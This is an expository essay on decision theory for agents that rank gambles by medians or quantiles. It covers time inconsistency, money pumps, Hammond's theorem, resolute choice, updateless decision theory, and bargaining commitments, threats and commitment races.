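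Another approach keeps the quantile of the final total as the agent's objective and looks for a plan that the agent will never want to leave. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2021) treats an investor at each moment as a separate player in a game. A plan is an equilibrium if the investor can never raise the quantile by departing from the plan briefly and then returning to it.

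The investor divides its wealth between a safe asset and stocks, trades continuously until a fixed date, and ranks plans by a quantile of its final wealth. Stock prices move continuously, with known average returns and volatility. The amount held in stocks is a fixed sum plus a fixed share of wealth, though both can change over time. Among plans of this kind, the result depends on the quantile:

- Below the median, the only equilibrium is to hold no stocks at all.
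- At the median, the investor sets a floor for its wealth and invests everything above the floor by the Kelly rule.
- Above the median, there is no equilibrium.

The published version, *Dynamic portfolio selection under quantile maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2025), also concludes that only the median gives a viable plan.

To see why, suppose the investor keeps a constant share v of its wealth in a single stock, which has an average return of b above the safe rate and a volatility of σ. If T years remain, the quantile of the growth in the logarithm of its wealth, relative to the safe asset, is

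(bv − σ²v²/2)T + zσv√T.

The number z is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution. It is negative for quantiles below the median, zero at the median and positive above it. When T is small, √T is much larger than T, so the last term determines the investor's choice.

For a stock with b = 4% and σ = 20%, an investor that maximises the 40% quantile (z is about −0.25) has a best constant share of 60% with ten years left and zero with eighteen months left. The investor can predict that it will sell its stocks before the end, which leaves them less time to pay off. It therefore wants to sell earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the start. An investor that maximises a quantile above the median has the opposite problem. As the end approaches, the last term makes volatility more attractive, and the investor wants to take unlimited risk.

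At the median the last term disappears, and the best share is the Kelly share, b/σ², however much time is left. For this stock, that is 100%. But any floor below the investor's initial wealth gives an equilibrium. Ignoring interest on the safe asset, an investor that starts with $100 and has ten years to invest has a median final wealth of about $109 if the floor is $60 and about $122 if it is zero.

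He et al. proved that a lower floor gives a higher median at every moment, but an investor in the $60 equilibrium can't gain by briefly ignoring its floor, because it expects to return to that floor afterwards. A counterparty could charge the investor up to $10.87 for a contract that binds the investor to a floor of zero. The investor could have adopted the same plan for free if it had trusted itself to follow through.

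He and colleagues also show that the equilibrium plan maximises the expected logarithm of wealth above the floor. In this market, the median investor therefore trades exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, which protects it from pumps built from these assets. They stress that their proof covers only the market they studied. A counterparty can go outside that market by offering tickets A and B, and the investor will again pay $3 to keep B.

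He and colleagues prefer the equilibrium to the alternatives. A naive investor takes unlimited risk near the end and finishes with a lower median. Committing at the start to the plan that maximises the median can require arbitrarily large holdings of stocks. That plan also caps final wealth, because gains above the median don't increase the median.

### Fixing the plan and keeping a running total

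An agent that intends to follow one plan throughout can compute that plan by working backwards from a target instead of from the median. For any target x, finding the policy most likely to reach at least x is an ordinary expected-utility problem, with a utility of 1 for reaching x and 0 for falling short. Dynamic programming can solve it if the agent keeps track of how much more it needs to reach x. The best median is the highest target that some policy reaches with a probability above one half.

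Suppose the target in the $10 example is $10. After a failed draw, the agent still needs the full $10. Ticket A can't provide that, but B has a 40% chance of doing so, so the agent keeps B. Its overall chance of reaching the target is 64%, the highest any policy can achieve.

A similar method works for conditional value at risk, the average of the worst share α of outcomes. One can write it as

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − X, 0)]/α }.

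For a fixed threshold b, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b. This is again an expected-utility problem, so the agent can solve it by working backwards if it knows its accumulated gains. It then picks the threshold that gives the highest score.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this method in 2011, and it is now common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from numerical rewards. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses it and notes that the agent can't do better by randomising its choices. Learning such a policy from experience is harder. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) explains that adding the running total makes rewards sparse, so the program gets little information about which of its earlier actions helped. Researchers often work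 around this by capping the rewards or adjusting the level of risk aversion in stages during training.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total "stock". They combine it with a method that computes the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the mean. Such methods can maximise conditional value at risk or keep a total close to a target if they track the stock, but otherwise they can solve only problems that ordinary dynamic programming already solves. The researchers trained a single agent on the video game Pong, using the stock to tell it what score to aim for, and it could finish with various specific scores within a range.

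Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, have the agent track a changing quantile level instead of its gains. The level is the probability of bad outcomes that the agent can ignore. A median chooser starts at one half. In the $10 example, it has no bad outcomes to ignore if the draw succeeds, so it can apply the whole half to the 60% chance that the draw fails. After a failed draw, its level is therefore 0.5/0.6, or five sixths. At that level, B is worth $10 and A is worth $1, so the agent keeps B.

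*Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) had already shown that the level has to change over time in this way. An observer who didn't know the plan might think the agent had suddenly become fond of risk. Hau and colleagues' method can learn the policy without knowing the probabilities in advance. But because the level can take any value between 0 and 1, the program has to approximate it, which gives only upper and lower bounds on the best quantile.

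*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) mentions a compromise for agents that may not be able to keep to such a plan. At the start, the agent chooses a policy that does reasonably well by the standards of the first step and every later one. It accepts a lower initial quantile so that it has less reason to deviate.

### Computing costs and remaining weaknesses

Nested quantiles need the least memory because the agent stores one value for each state, as it would for the mean. They can still be hard to compute. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) uses them because the quantile of the total is time-inconsistent, but it has to approximate the solution for realistic portfolios with many assets and trading costs.

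To find an equilibrium, the agent needs the whole distribution of its future gains from each state, given its later choices. Even then, there may be no equilibrium or infinitely many. If the agent also keeps a running total, it has to store a value for each combination of state and total. With 1,000 states and totals of up to $1,000 tracked to the cent, that is about 100 million values instead of 1,000.

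The table compares the three approaches for a median chooser. The bets are the same 1,000 as before, with the results announced one at a time.

| | Nested medians | Equilibrium | Plan fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent stores for each state | One value | A distribution of future gains | One value for each running total |
| Bets accepted out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 68 | 68 |
| Expected loss on the bets | $9,000 | $612 | $612 |
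| How a counterparty can cause a sure loss | By changing when the agent hears results | By charging to restrict its later choices | Neither method works if the agent keeps to the plan |

The equilibrium agent accepts the last 68 bets. When 68 or fewer remain, taking all of them raises its median. When 69 remain, it knows it will accept the next 68, and accepting this one too would lower its median from $68 to minus $931. It therefore refuses that bet and, for the same reason, every bet before it.

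An agent that follows the fixed plan avoids both kinds of sure loss because, once it has set its target, it acts like an expected-utility maximiser with an odd utility function. This does not settle whether it is rational to stay with the plan after a failed draw.

The odd utility function has its own drawback. Suppose the agent aims for $68 and loses one of its first 68 bets. Even if it won every remaining bet, it could not get back above zero. It can no longer reach its target, so under this plan it has no reason to refuse the other bets, or even to refuse to give its money away. An agent that maximises conditional value at risk doesn't have this problem, because every dollar below its threshold still counts.

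## Committing to a whole policy in advance

An agent that keeps ticket B after a failed draw holds a ticket it would reject if it faced the same choice afresh. Defenders of commitment think this is sensible because keeping B was part of the best plan. Critics think a rational agent considers only what it can still get. A theorem by the economist Peter Hammond shows why this disagreement matters.

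### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 Hammond proved that independence follows from conditions on how an agent behaves when a decision unfolds in stages. Later writers usually state two:

- Dynamic consistency: when the agent reaches a choice, it does what it had planned to do there.
- Consequentialism: what it does there depends only on what can still happen. (The word means something else in ethics.)

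To prove this, suppose an event with probability p leads to a choice between A and B, and otherwise the agent gets C. Planning to take A amounts to the gamble pA + (1 − p)C, and planning to take B amounts to pB + (1 − p)C. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers the first gamble exactly when it would take A on reaching the choice. By consequentialism, it would take A there exactly when it prefers A to B in a choice where C was never possible. So it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C exactly when it prefers A to B, whatever C and p are, which is the independence axiom.

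Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells an example from Howard Raiffa that makes both conditions look like common sense. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and you will draw one at nine o'clock. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. A white ball lets you choose between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 someone asks which you would choose if you drew a white ball. Does your answer depend on what an orange ball pays, and would it change at 9:05, when you were holding a white ball? Anyone who says no to both questions cannot make the usual Allais choices, because the two Allais problems differ only in whether an orange ball pays $1 million or nothing.

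The proof also relies on a third assumption, which Lotito calls reduction. Under reduction, the agent cares about a plan's overall probabilities and not about how many stages they are split into. Because the agent with nested medians rejects reduction, the theorem does not apply to it and the repackaging pump works on it.

Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, presents a machine-written summary of Hammond's 1988 paper, and Hammond called the summary very good. In the 1988 paper, "consequentialism" means that two decision trees with the same achievable consequences must lead to the same consequences, and "consistency" means that a choice doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Later writers use "consequentialism" for what Hammond calls "consistency". Hammond's conditions must hold in every possible finite decision tree, and adding continuity strengthens the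 result to full expected utility. Anything that ought to affect the decision, such as regret, must count as part of the consequences.

### Resolute choice

Someone who wants to keep both the median and reduction has to give up one of the two main conditions. Sarin and Wakker (1998) observe that naively using rules other than expected utility leads to inconsistent behaviour, and that several authors have looked for better ways to use them. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed dropping consequentialism. In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he set out resolute choice, in which the agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start.

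Lotito illustrates the idea with Hammond's story of a potential addict, who would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, but who will prefer to continue once he has started. If he ignores this, he becomes an addict, and if he foresees it, he never starts. If he is resolute, he takes the drug and stops as planned. He then gets the outcome he most wanted at the start, but he has to stop at a time when he would prefer to continue.

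It requires less in the $10 draw. Suppose the agent starts with B. The counterparty offers to go away for $3. If the agent refuses and the draw fails, the counterparty will offer to exchange B for A.

| How the agent chooses | Draw succeeds (40%) | Draw fails, B would pay (24%) | Draw fails, B would not pay (36%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each offer as it comes | $10 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
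| Uses foresight | $7 | $7 | −$3 | $7 |
| Keeps to its opening plan | $10 | $10 | $0 | $10 |

The resolute agent refuses both offers and pays nothing. If it starts with A and can buy B for 10 cents, it buys B and then refuses to swap back. It has paid once, for a ticket it wanted and still has, and is $1.70 better off on average.

Keeping to the plan can still be expensive. Suppose that after the failed draw a passer-by offers $9.50 for B, which is worth $4 on average. A policy of accepting the offer would give the agent a 40% chance of $10 and a 60% chance of $9.50, for a median of $9.50. A policy of refusing has a median of $10. The resolute median chooser therefore turns down $9.50 for a ticket that will probably pay nothing. Nobody has taken money from it, but refusing leaves it $5.50 worse off on average.

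### Machina's defence

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that consequentialism begs the question. An agent that violates independence cares about how the branches of a gamble combine. Consequentialism requires it to ignore the other branches once one of them comes up, which the agent rejects. Machina held that a risk the agent has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. After a failed draw, his agent still compares the 40% chance of $10 that it had, combined with A, to the same chance combined with B. The gamble with B still has the higher median, so the agent keeps B.

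His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. If only the future counted, the mother would face the same choice as before and ought to toss again. Instead, she sensibly gives Abigail the treat.

Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat given without a toss. Once the outcomes include this difference, she doesn't need to consider branches that didn't happen. This seems right, and it makes the example less useful to a median chooser, who values a dollar the same however the draw turned out.

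Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, find Machina's objection compelling but think an agent that does not maximise expected utility can still keep part of consequentialism. Missing a prize might disappoint an agent because it has lost an opportunity. But if its original first choice is still available, and every option it now faces was available at the start, it has no reason for disappointment or elation, so its first choice should still be acceptable. Gul and Lantto call this weak consequentialism.

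For a consistent agent whose preferences are continuous and always favour better odds of better outcomes, weak consequentialism is provably equivalent to betweenness. If an agent with this property likes two gambles equally, it likes any mixture of them just as much. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² lacks this property. It values a sure $25 and a coin flip for $100 at 25 each, but values an even chance of getting one or the other at 18.75. It therefore violates even weak consequentialism in some decision tree.

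Medians do satisfy betweenness, since mixing two gambles that each have a median of $10 gives another with a median of $10. The theorem doesn't cover median choosers, because they violate continuity. But weak consequentialism gives them no reason to abandon B in the $10 draw. It doesn't apply there, because at the start each ticket was available only in combination with the 40% chance of $10.

### One choice among all policies

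Armstrong and Houshalter reach a similar conclusion without appealing to resolve. Their agent chooses once, picking the complete policy with the best median outcome, and then carries it out. Houshalter argued that a single choice can't be inconsistent with itself, so nobody can money-pump the agent. Armstrong added that, once the agent has its policy, an agent maximising some utility function would almost certainly behave identically. In the $10 draw, that function depends only on whether the agent reaches $10.

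Alex Mennen objected that an agent can be inconsistent across possible situations even if it makes only one decision in each. His example has three outcomes and two scenarios, and the tickets from the $10 draw fit it:

- In scenario X, which has a probability of 1/3, the agent chooses ticket A or ticket B.
- In scenario Y, which has a probability of 2/3, it also chooses a ticket, but then a coin flip decides whether it gets that ticket or a sure $10.

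As before, ticket A pays $1 and ticket B has a 40% chance of paying $10. Suppose B is free in X, A is free in Y, and the other ticket costs 50 cents in each case.

An agent in X pays for A because A gives it 50 cents for sure, while B has a median of $0. An agent in Y pays for B because B gives it a 70% chance of $9.50, while A would give it an even chance of $1 or $10, with a median of $1.

Before the scenario is known, these choices give a 46.7% chance of $10, a 33.3% chance of $1 and a 20% chance of nothing, minus 50 cents in every case. The opposite choices, B in X and A in Y, give the same chances without the 50-cent charge. The chances match because Y is twice as likely as X but delivers the ticket only half the time, so each ticket has a one-in-three chance of reaching the agent under either policy. The agent isn't certain to do worse, because in X it ends up with 50 cents, which is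 better than a B that pays nothing. But the mean, median and every other quantile of its payoff are 50 cents lower than they needed to be.

The table shows that choosing a policy differs from choosing a decision for a median chooser that picks its policy before it learns the scenario. This contradicts Mennen's claim that the two are the same here because each scenario contains only one decision.

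| Ticket in X | Ticket in Y | Median result | Mean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 cents) | B (50 cents) | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| B (free) | A (free) | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| A (50 cents) | A (free) | $1.00 | $3.83 |
| B (free) | B (50 cents) | $9.50 | $5.67 |

It takes B in both scenarios. It pays the fee in Y, but it gets a 60% chance of a large prize, which no free policy offers. It would never choose the policy in the first row, because the policy in the second row is the same gamble plus 50 cents. The same is true of any rule under which a sure loss of 50 cents is bad.

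Mennen's objection therefore succeeds against an agent that waits to see which scenario it is in and then picks the option with the best median outcome, even if it will make only one decision. Houshalter's defence works only if the policy also covers situations the agent might have been in but isn't.

### Gustafsson's six readings

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops sounding plausible once someone spells out how it works. He finds six versions in the literature and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments.

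On the counter-preferential reading, the agent follows its plan and keeps B after the failed draw, even though it prefers A. Gustafsson considers this plainly irrational. The description of an outcome should already include everything the agent cares about, so if it prefers A all things considered, it has no remaining reason to keep B. David Gauthier suggested that it may have one, because following the plan turns out better than never having adopted it would have. Here, the plan beats paying the counterparty $3. Gustafsson, following Michael Bratman, replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to carry it out, because after the draw the alternative to keeping B is taking A, which the agent prefers.

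On the revision reading, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. It comes to prefer B to A after a failed draw, so it feels no temptation. Gustafsson has three objections. First, if an agent has to acquire new preferences to avoid exploitation, that counts against the old ones, so the defence concedes the argument. Second, revising one's preferences is something an agent does, so it belongs in the decision tree as an option. The original problem had no such option, so the defence answers a different problem. Third, if the tree does include revision, one can attach a cost to it. In the $10 draw, if that cost were above $3, the agent would pay the counterparty rather than revise.

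On the constraint reading, adopting the plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people who have made a plan can still break it, even if they never do. He also repeats the two objections about extra options. First, an agent that can bind itself has an option that the agent in the original problem lacked, just as Odysseus sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast is a different option from sailing past them untied. Second, the agent would not bind itself if doing so had a large enough downside.

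The remaining readings either treat the agent's steadfastness as one of its preferences or weaken the demand. McClennen at one point gave the agent a second-order preference for sticking to plans. Gustafsson says that any such preference should already be part of the agent's overall preferences, to which the axioms apply. The fine-grained reading includes it among them by treating "B, as planned" and "B, against the plan" as different outcomes. Gustafsson allows that this could block the money pumps but thinks the preference is irrational. In his view, merely having decided to do something gives you no reason to do it now, and once the money is gone, caring that you were pumped is caring about a sunk cost.

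Under the conservative reading, which is the least demanding, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. A median chooser prefers A after a failed draw, so this kind of commitment does not protect it.

### A machine that someone else has bound

Gustafsson's objection about ability is persuasive when applied to people. It is much weaker for a machine, because a designer can write a program that holds B through the draw and has no way to exchange it.

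His other objections still apply. He would reply that binding is an extra option, which the designer had and the agent in the original problem did not. He would add that a bound machine hasn't beaten the money pump, because it never gets to choose whether to take the second offer. And if the designer wants to bind the machine because the designer ranks gambles by their median, this only confirms that agents with such preferences need outside help.

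The reply seems sound as a defence of the argument about rationality, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the machine will lose money. Gustafsson makes binding unattractive by attaching a cost to it. A counterparty who arrives after the designer has bound the machine to a policy can't charge for that binding, so the $3 offer fails whether or not the preferences behind the policy were rational.

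In practice, the designer has to bind the machine to a policy before the draw, and the policy has to cover offers that nobody has made yet. A machine that holds B but remains free to sell other things, or to sign contracts that amount to selling B, can still be exploited through the same trades in a different form. A fixed policy also creates a separate danger, because others can predict it and target it with threats.

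### A rule for agents with incomplete preferences

Committing to a policy is easier to defend when the commitment never conflicts with what the agent wants. Elliott Thornley, a critic of coherence arguments, found a case of this among agents that have incomplete preferences.

Suppose an agent can have a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer either to the other. It still has no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. If it had been indifferent, it would now prefer the egg and the dollar, so its preferences have a gap. A counterparty can try to exploit this gap by offering two trades. The agent first swaps the egg and a dollar for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. It had no preference against either trade, but it has lost a dollar.

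Thornley's rule blocks this by forbidding the agent to take an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The agent gave up the egg and the dollar, so it must now refuse the egg alone. It can do so without regret because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

An agent with transitive preferences, foresight and knowledge of the coming offers never has to act against a preference to follow the rule. Suppose it had to. The agent turned down A earlier and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B, because B is worse than A, so the agent must take C, although C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Both later options were therefore worse than A, and an agent with foresight would not have turned A down to reach them.

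Gustafsson's objection about acting against one's preferences therefore doesn't apply. He objects to the conservative reading on different grounds. If the agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg, it is hard to see why taking the egg now would be irrational. He may be right, but Thornley's argument doesn't require that deviating from the rule be irrational. Thornley claims that capable agents have good reason to adopt the rule, so one shouldn't assume that they will end up with complete preferences.

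Hammond's theorem doesn't settle this either. It assumes that the agent always finds some option acceptable, and it treats two acceptable options as equally good. In reply to Grilo, Anthony DiGiovanni pointed out that such results show only that one can describe an agent's behaviour as if its preferences were complete.

A median chooser is not protected so easily, because its preferences are complete and its ranking of A and B reverses when the draw fails. Suppose it has refused to pay the $3. Judged from the start, ending up with A is worse than the deal it turned down, so the rule requires it to refuse A. But by then it strictly prefers A to B. The proof assumes that the agent's ranking doesn't change. Since it does change here, the rule again becomes the counter-preferential version of resolute choice.

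### Updateless decision theory

Most decision theories tell an agent to revise its probabilities when it learns something and then choose the best action. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells it to keep asking which policy looked best before it learned anything. A policy π assigns an action to every possible observation. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility by its initial probabilities,

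π* = the policy that maximises Σ P(w) × u(what happens in w if the agent follows π), summing over possible worlds w,

and then does whatever π* prescribes for what it has actually observed.

In ordinary gambles, committing to a whole policy in advance changes nothing for an expected-utility maximiser. The policy's expected utility is a sum with one term for each observation, and each term depends only on the action taken after that observation, so the best policy takes the best action after each one. This reasoning fails when what happens after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another.

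A thought experiment from the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom* shows how this can happen. A perfect predictor tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed and asks for $1. Beforehand, the predictor worked out whether the agent would have paid if the coin had landed the other way, and imposed a penalty of, say, $1,000 if not. After heads, the agent can't affect the penalty, which depends on what it would have done after tails, so refusing saves $1. The same reasoning applies after tails. An agent that considers only what can still happen therefore refuses and loses $1,000 however the coin lands, while an updateless agent pays and loses $1.

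So an expected-utility maximiser can also end up $999 worse off in every outcome if it sticks to consequentialism. The example requires an extraordinary predictor, while the $10 draw requires only a counterparty with two tickets. But it shows that the case for choosing whole policies doesn't depend on ranking options by their median outcomes.

Armstrong's proposal has the same structure but ranks policies by their medians. When Mennen asked whether he meant something like updateless decision theory with medians, Armstrong said he did. With medians, choosing a whole policy matters even in ordinary gambles, because a policy's median can't be split into separate parts for each observation.

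### The 2026 exchange

In *On The Independence Axiom*, Ihor Kendiukhov used Hammond's theorem to argue that dynamic consistency is what prevents money pumps, so an agent can drop consequentialism and independence together and remain safe. He proposed resolute choice as the way to do this.

Kendiukhov first added that agents with foresight are immune too. Thornley pointed out that foresight can lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, and Kendiukhov accepted this and added a note to the essay. Another reader illustrated how much such an agent might pay. A driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the hitchhiker is going to pay him $100 in town, and the hitchhiker knows that he won't pay once he is safe. If the hitchhiker values his life at $1 million, he would give someone $999,999 for a promise to reward him with $100.01 for paying the driver. The reader thought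 that further offers could repeat the trick forever. When someone else objected that the victim would have to be wrong about the next offer every time, the reader conceded that the hitchhiker would pay only a few times, perhaps once.

Thornley's main criticism was that Kendiukhov hadn't dealt with Gustafsson's argument that a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or changes them, and that neither defends the preferences it started with. Kendiukhov answered that his agent does neither, because its preferences are about the whole course of events and it ranks the same plan first at every point. On this view, the agent seems to act against its preferences only if one assumes that its real preferences are only about what is still to come.

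This is Machina's position again, and it is coherent, but it raises the question of how the agent violates independence if it never prefers A to B after a failed draw. One reader asked a similar question about the Allais choices, and another replied that the agent would still choose A in a one-off choice between the two. On that reply, the agent does violate independence, but it treats two situations with identical prospects differently because of a draw that is over. Kendiukhov and Machina accept this, while Gustafsson regards it as the mistake.

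Another critic granted that resolute choice blocks the pumps but found no argument that anyone should adopt it. Kendiukhov's favourite example is an investor who maximises long-run growth, but his description of the investor fits any agent that follows its plans, including an expected-utility maximiser. To show that the investor gives up consequentialism, he would need a case where the investor keeps to the plan even though choosing afresh would favour leaving it. The essay contains no such case for the investor, though the $10 draw is one for the median chooser. The critic also thought it odd to reject money pumps because they cost the agent money while accepting a rule that makes it pass up better options.

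Another objection is that it is unclear when the agent is supposed to choose its plan. In a toy problem it can choose when the game begins, but real agents are always in the middle of something. This difficulty is serious for agents that rank gambles by their medians. An agent that first thinks about its policy just before the draw will hold B, while one that first does so just after a failed draw will take A, even though both have the same tickets, information and way of ranking gambles.

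The exchange also covered updateless decision theory. Kendiukhov quoted a 2022 comment in which Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of agency, called expected utility maximisation a mistake. Garrabrant's reason was that every argument for utility he knew of relies on the assumption that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it has observed that it isn't in them. Kendiukhov took this to mean that updateless agents violate independence, since the value they give to an action after a coin lands heads depends on what they would do after tails. Dai partly agreed, recalling that the theory came in part from asking what happens without independence. His original version still used expected utility as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics, and as far as he knows nobody has found the replacement.

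Another reader disagreed with Kendiukhov's inference, arguing that an updateless agent has a utility function and maximises its expectation, so it satisfies independence when it ranks policies, and only its separate actions seem to violate it. This seems correct for the theory in its standard form. The theory gives up consequentialism but keeps expected utility, so it can't count as evidence against averaging. It supports choosing whole policies, but an agent that does so still has to decide whether to rank them by the mean, the median or something else.

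Steven Byrnes asked whether, in a free market full of different AI agents, those that satisfy independence would gradually gain control of more resources. One reply was that the answer depends on how you measure control. Agents that maximise average holdings will do well if you compare averages, but any other measure will favour the agents that maximise it.

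## How counterparties exploit an agent whose policy is fixed

An agent that keeps to its opening plan won't pay to swap tickets back and forth, but anyone who knows the plan can work out how the agent will answer every offer. A counterparty can use this to set prices or choose threats that will work. An agent that maximises expected utility faces the same danger once others can predict what it will do, so the danger doesn't come from ranking gambles by their median.

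### A repeated sale

Suppose a buyer deals with many sellers, one after another. Each item costs the seller $20 and is worth $100 to the buyer, so every sale creates $80 for the two to divide. Some sellers adapt by finding out the most the buyer will pay and charging that. Others have committed to a fixed price of $60.

If adaptive sellers know that the buyer will accept any price below $100, they charge $99.99 and the buyer keeps one cent. If the buyer instead commits to a limit of $50, an adaptive seller must charge $50 or lose the sale, so the buyer keeps $50. But the buyer can no longer trade with the sellers who have committed to $60.

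| Most the buyer will pay | Buyer keeps, with an adaptive seller | Buyer keeps, with a seller committed to $60 |
|---|---|---|
| $99.99 | $0.01 | $40 |
| $60 | $40 | $40 |
| $50 | $50 | $0 |
| $21 | $79 | $0 |

If a share q of sellers has committed to $60, a buyer with a $50 limit earns an average of 50(1 − q) dollars per seller, while a buyer with a $60 limit earns $40. The $50 limit is therefore better only if fewer than one in five sellers have committed to $60.

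A median chooser that sets its limit for a single sale gets this wrong. It prefers the $50 limit as long as fewer than half of the sellers have committed, because the median result is then $50, even though that limit earns only $30 on average if 40% have committed. If it instead sets one limit for a long series of sales and looks at the median total, it prefers the $50 limit only when fewer than about one in five sellers have committed.

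Against a buyer whose limit is already fixed, an adaptive seller never does worse than one that insists on $60, and it also sells to buyers who won't pay that much. But adaptive sellers make low limits profitable. If every seller adapted, the buyer could commit to $20.01 and take almost all of the $80.

The limit helps only if sellers know about it. A seller who expects the buyer to pay up to $99.99 will ask for that much and lose the sale. If he then lowers his price by $10 after each refusal, he will lose five sales in all before he reaches $49.99. A buyer with a low limit should therefore advertise it, while a buyer that would pay almost anything should hide that.

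### Binding oneself first

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described how people can gain by giving up options. In his example, a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

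The seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. If the third party refuses, the seller can sell for $16,000, and the third party gets nothing. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. Similarly, if the designer of a bound machine can change its limit, the seller will negotiate with the designer instead.

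Schelling then imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. Whoever makes the first binding offer wins, because the other person can only take it or leave it. If people bargain by letter, however, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. They are then bound to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. Someone who can't receive letters has an advantage if the other side knows this, because no letter can deter him.

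Schelling argued that if only some people can bind themselves, and everyone knows who they are, those people have the advantage. The same applies to agents with inflexible instructions. For example, a buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months is in a stronger position than one who is free to negotiate.

### Threats against agents that give in

A threat works like a firm price, except that the victim would have been better off never meeting the person who makes it. Suppose someone can destroy property worth $100 to the agent and demands $40 to leave it alone. If the agent refuses, carrying out the threat costs the threatener $5 and gains him nothing, so he needs some way to commit himself to carrying it out.

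Once he has done so, an expected-utility maximiser that considers only what can still happen will pay, because losing $40 is better than losing $100. Kokotajlo (2019) calls such agents both bullies and cowards in *The Commitment Races problem*. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation can stop them from giving in, since a child who hands over lunch money today may have to do so again tomorrow. But this fails when the stakes are high enough or few others are watching.

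An agent can instead commit to refusing every demand. A person who checks its policy first will see that a threat would gain nothing and not make one. Others may have bound themselves to threaten everyone without checking. If they make up a share q of the people the agent meets, refusing costs it 100q dollars per person on average. Paying costs it $40 per person, because everyone will threaten an agent that pays. Refusing is therefore better when q is below 40%.

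Ranking options by their median outcome changes which threats work. Suppose someone threatens an agent once with a $100 loss, and the agent can't tell whether it is a bluff. An agent that maximises average money would pay up to $100 times the probability that the threat is real. A median chooser would pay nothing if that probability is below one half and up to $99.99 if it is above. This protects the median chooser from most bluffs, including Pascal's mugger. But a threatener who raises his credibility from 49% to 51% can collect almost $100 more from the median chooser, compared with only $2 more from the agent that maximises average money.

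### Commitment races

If the first side to commit wins, each side has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

Suppose a driver who goes straight gains 10 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves loses 10. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, each loses 100. A driver who can't see what the other has done, and thinks the other will swerve with probability p, expects 10p − 100(1 − p) from going straight and −10(1 − p) from swerving. Going straight has the higher expected payoff when p is above 90%, so two expected-utility maximisers who are that confident will crash.

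A median chooser goes straight whenever p is above one half, because its median result is then a gain of 10. When p is 51%, going straight loses about 44 on average, while swerving loses about 5. The median chooser is therefore much more likely to commit too early, though here too it would be more careful if it judged a long series of games together.

Kokotajlo stresses that being first in such a race depends on what each side knows, not on who commits earlier in time. An agent that learns about another's commitment before making its own will adjust to it, so it may prefer not to learn. Even predicting the other side's behaviour can be a disadvantage. If the agent concludes that the other driver will never swerve, it will swerve, and a driver who can predict this has a reason never to swerve.

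Updateless decision theory, which has an agent keep to the policy that looked best before it learned anything, doesn't remove this problem. An updateless driver who starts out 95% confident that others will swerve goes straight, even against a driver who has already thrown out the steering wheel. This works well if the initial belief was right, but if two such drivers meet, both go straight and crash.

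An agent faces a trade-off between knowing more and being harder to manipulate. It can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to ignore, because that decision would still depend on what it had learned, so a counterparty could influence it. The agent can ignore some kinds of information and use others, but which kinds are safe to use depends on which counterparties it will meet.

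Commitments made to prevent bullying can also conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

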